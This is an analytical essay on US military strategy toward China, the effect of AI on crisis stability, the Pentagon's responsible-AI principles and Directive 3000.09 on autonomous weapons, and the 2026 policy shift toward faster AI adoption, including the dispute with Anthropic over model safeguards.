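Four years without an invasion would be weak evidence that Austin's doctrine works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an invasion over four years was 4 percent without the doctrine and 2 percent with it, so that the doctrine halved the risk. The probability of four peaceful years would then be 96 percent without the doctrine and 98 percent with it. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that the doctrine worked should be only about 50.5 percent confident after those four years.

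China's behavior short of war is easier to observe, and most of it is discouraging. Kahl believed Beijing was trying to establish a "new normal" around Taiwan and had used its exercises after Pelosi's visit partly to rehearse a blockade. In the near term, he worried more about an accident. In May 2022 a Chinese fighter flew in front of an Australian reconnaissance plane and released flares and chaff, which are decoys against missiles. Some of the chaff went into the Australian plane's engine. Kahl said that when American officials complained about such encounters in international airspace, the Chinese answered that the planes were too close to China.

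It would be unfair to count every incident of this kind as a failure of the 2022 strategy, because the Pentagon had said that it would respond selectively to coercion below the level of war and that diplomacy or economic measures would often work better. But much of the pressure on Taiwan was the kind of coercion that Austin's department had promised to do the least about.

### Faster decisions in a crisis

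One danger of military AI is that it can shorten the time people have to think before they act. In their January 2026 essay *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that AI speeds up the whole sequence from detection to response and also filters what commanders see. A commander may formally make the decision after software has already selected the evidence and the options. If an enemy has corrupted the data, the commander may not notice.

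Rival militaries are developing what the PLA calls "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout. Annett and Giordano think this competition pushes the United States to adopt AI quickly and leaves less patience for evaluation and debate. They do not oppose adoption, but they want war games to examine how AI affects crisis stability and leaders' perception of threats.

In a hypothetical version of the Australian incident, software on both sides classifies the maneuver as an attack and recommends a response within seconds. Officers who would once have waited to hear from the pilot might now fear that the other side will act first.

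Faster analysis could also make a crisis safer. If leaders have 30 minutes to respond to a warning and AI cuts the analysis from 20 minutes to two, they gain 18 minutes to think or to call the other government. But the crisis becomes more dangerous if they use the saved time to act sooner, and they have a reason to if they fear the enemy will do the same. Austin praised AI for both speed and rigor, but he did not explain which would take priority when the two conflicted.

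His department responded with plans to manage escalation. In its 2022 strategy, it promised to study how conflicts might escalate, plan for impaired communications and practice using crisis lines with competitors. These measures are sensible, but that passage focused on space and cyberspace and did not mention AI. The crisis lines also needed Chinese cooperation, which Beijing withdrew when it was angry.

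Annett and Giordano describe a plausible way AI could make a crisis worse but do not estimate how likely it is. Their essay is an argument about how commanders make decisions and contains no simulated crises or historical cases.

### The closing window

A technology race can also create danger before anyone uses the technology, because leaders who think their chances of success will soon disappear have a reason to attack now.

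The earlier table ended with an adversary that attacks at p = 0.45 because it expects to gain nothing by waiting. A technology race could put China in that position. Suppose the United States announces autonomous weapons and targeting software that will cut p to 0.3 in five years. An invasion would then be worth 30 − 40 = −10. If Chinese leaders believe the same technology will also close off their other ways of gaining Taiwan, R falls from 10 to 0.

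Attacking now is still worth 5, so a program that American planners intended as a deterrent leads China to attack. With R at 0, the United States would have to get p below 0.4 to prevent the attack, rather than below 0.5 as before.

The 2022 strategy's warning about unknowingly provoking aggression covers this kind of risk, and one Stimson contributor suggested that the Pentagon might also avoid provoking it knowingly. The problem was real because the Pentagon expected autonomous systems to strengthen denial only in the medium to long term. Hicks answered, in remarks published by the Department of War, that the United States had to deter China immediately, through 2027 and beyond. In the model, that means lowering p now with existing weapons, so that China has no gap to exploit. Assurances about Taiwan's status also help because they keep R from falling.

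The argument applies to submarines and missiles as much as to AI, and taken too far it would rule out any improvement in defense. It also holds only if Chinese leaders believe the military balance is shifting toward the United States. The defense commission found that China was outpacing the United States and that the balance would keep moving in China's favor without major changes. If Chinese leaders agree, they have a strong reason to wait.

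Critics therefore cannot easily argue both that American forces are falling hopelessly behind and that American technology is about to leave China unable to compete. Which danger is greater depends on what Chinese leaders believe. The PLA's interest in intelligentized warfare shows that China intends to compete in military AI, but it does not settle what those leaders believe, because a doctrine can call for systems long before soldiers have them. AI makes these beliefs especially unstable because each side has trouble measuring the other's software and could suddenly change its estimate.

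### What the 2026 strategy kept

On January 23, 2026, the Trump administration replaced Austin's strategy with the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*. The new strategy dropped most of his vocabulary but kept the method he had relied on most against China.

| Subject | 2022 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Central idea | Integrated deterrence | "America First" and peace through strength |
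| China | The pacing challenge | Second priority, after the homeland and the Western Hemisphere |
| Deterring China | Denial and resilience | A "strong denial defense" |
| Taiwan | Support for its self-defense | Not mentioned |
| Russia | Acute threat | "Persistent but manageable", with Europe taking the lead |
| Talks with the PLA | Keep lines open | Open a wider range of them |
| AI | Four mentions | One mention, about weapons production |

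The Pentagon plans a denial defense along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. This is close to the strategy Grieco, Spoehr and Luria had wanted, one based on making an attack fail. The Pentagon's plan still depends on allies, but with more emphasis on how much they should spend. NATO members have agreed to a spending target of 5 percent of GDP, and Washington wants allies elsewhere to match it.

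The omission of Taiwan may mean less than it seems to. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* cites reports that classified guidance from March 2025 called China the Pentagon's "sole pacing threat" and a sudden seizure of Taiwan its "sole pacing scenario". If those reports are accurate, the Pentagon kept Austin's planning standard, at least for a time, after it dropped his public language.

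The softer wording about China could itself affect deterrence. The Pentagon now says it does not want to dominate, strangle or humiliate China and that both countries can have a "decent peace". In the model, such assurances could raise R, but only if Beijing believes them. In CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, Bonny Lin and Brian Hart report that a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the Chinese foreign ministry, saw a "significant softening" of American rhetoric that might improve relations. But the scholar did not think Washington had given up or relaxed its effort to contain China. Austin's denials that he wanted a new Cold War had met the same suspicion.

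AI has almost no part in the new strategy's account of deterrence. The Pentagon mentions it there only as one of the advances that could help American industry produce weapons. It set out its larger ambitions for AI in a separate strategy, in which, according to Annett and Giordano, AI became a central pillar of national power.

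## Whether the military can move fast and stay responsible

### What Austin promised

Austin argued for adopting AI quickly and responsibly in the July 2021 speech that tied AI to deterrence. In *Defense Secretary Austin calls for ethical AI development*, Adamczyk (2021) summarized him as saying that the United States shared China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but had a different approach. Austin said the country would "compete to win" but "do it the right way". He stressed "responsibility and results", and Losey quoted him as not believing "for a minute" that the military had to sacrifice one for the other.

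Breaking Defense reported that Austin also admitted to "pressures" and "tensions", and said that evaluating the legal and ethical implications of new technology can take time. He promised to "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable" any AI system that did not behave as intended. To keep that promise, someone has to notice the misbehavior and still be able to communicate with the system, which is harder when an enemy is jamming the radio links.

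Reviews take time, but they may not slow the military down overall. Kathleen Hicks, Austin's deputy, argued that commanders adopt systems they trust, and that testing gives them a reason to trust one. A program that arrives early but goes unused saves no time. Hicks was still defending the policy near the end of Austin's term, telling a Washington forum in October 2024 that the Pentagon had worked hard to lead the world in responsible policies for military AI, according to *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use* (Olay, 2024).

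An invented example shows when Hicks would be right. Suppose a targeting program takes 12 months to build, or 18 with a thorough review. If it fails in service, the Army withdraws it for 18 months. Say the chance of failure is 50 percent without the review and 10 percent with it. The average wait for a working system is then 21 months without the review and 19.8 with it, so the review saves 1.2 months. But if the chance of failure without the review is only 30 percent, the average wait without it is 17.4 months, and skipping the review is faster.

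So Austin's claim cannot be true of every system. It is more plausible for a complicated weapon whose failures are expensive than for a cheap drone that a unit can replace next week. Measuring delay only in months also leaves out anyone the faulty system kills.

### Five principles, and a plan to apply them

Austin inherited the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. An outside advisory board drafted them, and his predecessor, Mark Esper, adopted them in February 2020. The table paraphrases the official wording and adds invented examples for a program that finds ships in satellite images.

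| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | An officer answers for a strike on the wrong ship |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Developers check whether the program mistakes one country's fishing boats for warships unusually often |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data | An investigator can find out which images the developers used |
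| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testing continues throughout its life | The Navy tests the program again before using it to find trucks |
| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | A commander shuts the program down when it starts flagging ferries |

None of the five principles prohibits any weapon. Losey pointed out that they were general and set no specific rules for AI in weapons. Senior officials had repeatedly rejected restrictions on AI decision-making, even over lethal force, arguing that limits might leave the United States behind its rivals.

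In June 2022 Hicks approved the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the job of applying the principles among Pentagon offices. Seven months later, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), she was still instructing officials to "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the principles and the plan. Almost three years after Esper adopted the principles, the Pentagon was still working out how an engineer could show that a weapon met them.

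### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and Hicks approved the revised version on January 25, 2023. One official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of War.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, but one sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

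Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more instructions.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before development, they check the design, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check test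 results, training and a completed legal review.

They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This rule fits Austin's argument best because fast reprogramming is itself a safeguard.

The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons; to supervised defenses that protect bases, crewed vehicles or drones by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects; or to non-lethal systems that use means such as jamming against equipment. The whole directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since added a provision to a defense bill, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that requires such waivers to be reported.

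The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare describes the belief that it does as widespread inside and outside the Pentagon. The directive also does not require a human to approve each attack. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This is wrong, because a commander can satisfy the rule by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

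The Biden administration tried to spread similar standards abroad. In February 2023 the State Department introduced a political declaration on military AI, which called for legal reviews, senior oversight, training, testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of Austin's term, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and the final version left out the first version's provision on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It may help allies fight together, but it does not restrict China, which Austin was trying to outpace.

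### Where the time went

At the Reagan Forum in December 2021, Austin complained about the Pentagon's slowness in buying new technology and about the "valley of death", in which a company builds a promising prototype and then struggles to get the military to adopt it. A start-up can run out of money while it waits for a contract. Ethics reviews did not create this problem, and abolishing them would not solve it.

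Replicator was the main attempt to show that the Pentagon could do better. Hicks announced in August 2023 that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. That November, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and personnel challenges. After the last deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build.

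Replicator missed its target by a wide margin, though Austin does not bear all of the blame because he had left office seven months before that deadline. The systems' unreliability also supports Hicks's argument that a weapon has to work before anyone will depend on it.

CJADC2, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, has a similar record. Hicks announced in early 2024 that a first working version was ready, and Austin claimed progress on both CJADC2 and Replicator in his farewell speech that December. Four months later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall framework for guiding CJADC2 investments or tracking progress. A first version could work without such a framework, but nobody could tell how close the whole project was to completion.

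The problem continued after Austin left office. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, an AI program for intelligence and targeting, the backbone of CJADC2, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* found that the services were still building their own versions on top of it or beside it. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Ukraine's system, Delta, put every drone, sensor and weapon on a single network. Volunteers had begun Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as troops asked for more, whereas the Pentagon started with a grand concept and spent years pushing it down to the troops.

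The organizations in charge have also kept changing. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon then asked for roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the Pentagon's top leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's scattered drone efforts. The command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), more than two years after Replicator's deadline.

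The delays on record came mostly from procurement, engineering and rivalry between the services. There is little sign that the directive's senior review delayed anything. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it was unclear in early 2023 whether any weapon had ever gone through it.

The directive may still have slowed work indirectly. A former official whose office revised it wrote in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. Someone who believes that will not propose one, and the lost time will not be counted as a review delay. This is a good reason to write clear rules, which was one purpose of the 2023 revision.

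### The case for binding limits

Campaigners for binding limits on autonomous weapons object that Austin's rules depend on the judgment of the institution that wants the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revised directive for keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clarifying it. It also saw the directive as a way to continue development, and warned that the United States would lose exclusive control of any weapons that left the country.

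In the 2026 war with Iran, Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS, or about one every minute and a half. Many officers can check targets at once, so the pace does not prove that nobody was paying attention. But American forces also struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military site. A person with formal control over a strike can still approve the wrong target if the information is outdated.

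The senior review does not cover software that only recommends targets, because the operator still selects them. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning as well. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change." CSIS would go further and treat the software that selects targets and directs drones as a weapon itself.

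A treaty would have to define what it forbids. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells and can fit several official definitions depending on its mode. A broad ban might outlaw a defense that soldiers already rely on. The usual alternative is to require "meaningful human control", but according to a 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the vagueness of "meaningful" has held up negotiations. Inspection would also be difficult, because an operator might be able to change a weapon's mode without any sign an inspector could see.

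These are good objections to a sweeping ban, but they do not rule out narrower bans. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would forbid the military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That decision is much easier to define than "autonomy". Campaigners are also right that a Pentagon policy may not last, because the next administration can rewrite it.

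### The case that safeguards cost speed

Hegseth put the opposite view into policy in January 2026, in an AI strategy meant to create an "AI-first" force. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned AI, meaning systems that may not do quite what their users intend. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption.

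The best evidence for this view comes from Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drones and uses hundreds of thousands a month. Engineers on each side keep adapting to the other's jamming. Under the 2023 directive, a substantial change in an approved weapon's algorithms, or in the countermeasures it is expected to face, can require a new senior review before development and another before fielding. In a long war, such changes might happen every few months, and a weapon could be out of date before three senior officials finished reviewing it.

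CSIS also argues that Russia, which has come closest to a fully autonomous drone, learns each time it uses one, and that the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. But CSIS recommends early experiments in American training exercises, with systematic evaluation of how the AI behaves and where it fails. Austin could have endorsed that approach, which is very different from accepting imperfect systems to save time.

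Hegseth also ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions against the company. In June Trump ordered agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly acted against his policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

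The government's argument is serious because voters do not elect AI executives, and a commander should not discover in the middle of an operation that a supplier has withdrawn its software. But a supplier that refuses in advance to sell for a certain purpose is less disruptive than one that switches off a working system, because the military can plan around the refusal. "Any lawful use" is also a loose limit when no American law specifically bans autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms ruled out a use that the Pentagon's directive would permit after review.

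### Which of Austin's rules survive

The 2023 directive was still in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that its definitions needed updating. Trump had ordered a new version within 90 days of June 5, or by September 3, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should pass a law requiring human judgment over the use of force.

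The five principles are part of the 2023 directive, so they apply to weapons for at least as long as the directive is in force. Trump's memorandum keeps some of their substance. It requires AI to be reliable, controllable and tested before use, and it holds commanders accountable. But it replaces the general commitment to reduce unintended bias with a ban on "ideological bias", and it has no clear equivalent of the rule that staff must be able to audit a system's methods and data. The political declaration was never binding, so the administration can ignore it without repealing anything.

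Austin's review process could become stronger than he left it. The Senate committee's draft would write it into law, require ways for operators to intervene, and create a record of failures and near misses. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, which came largely from Democrats, and the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for realistic weapons testing by two-thirds, forcing it to test fewer weapons, test them less thoroughly or delay tests.
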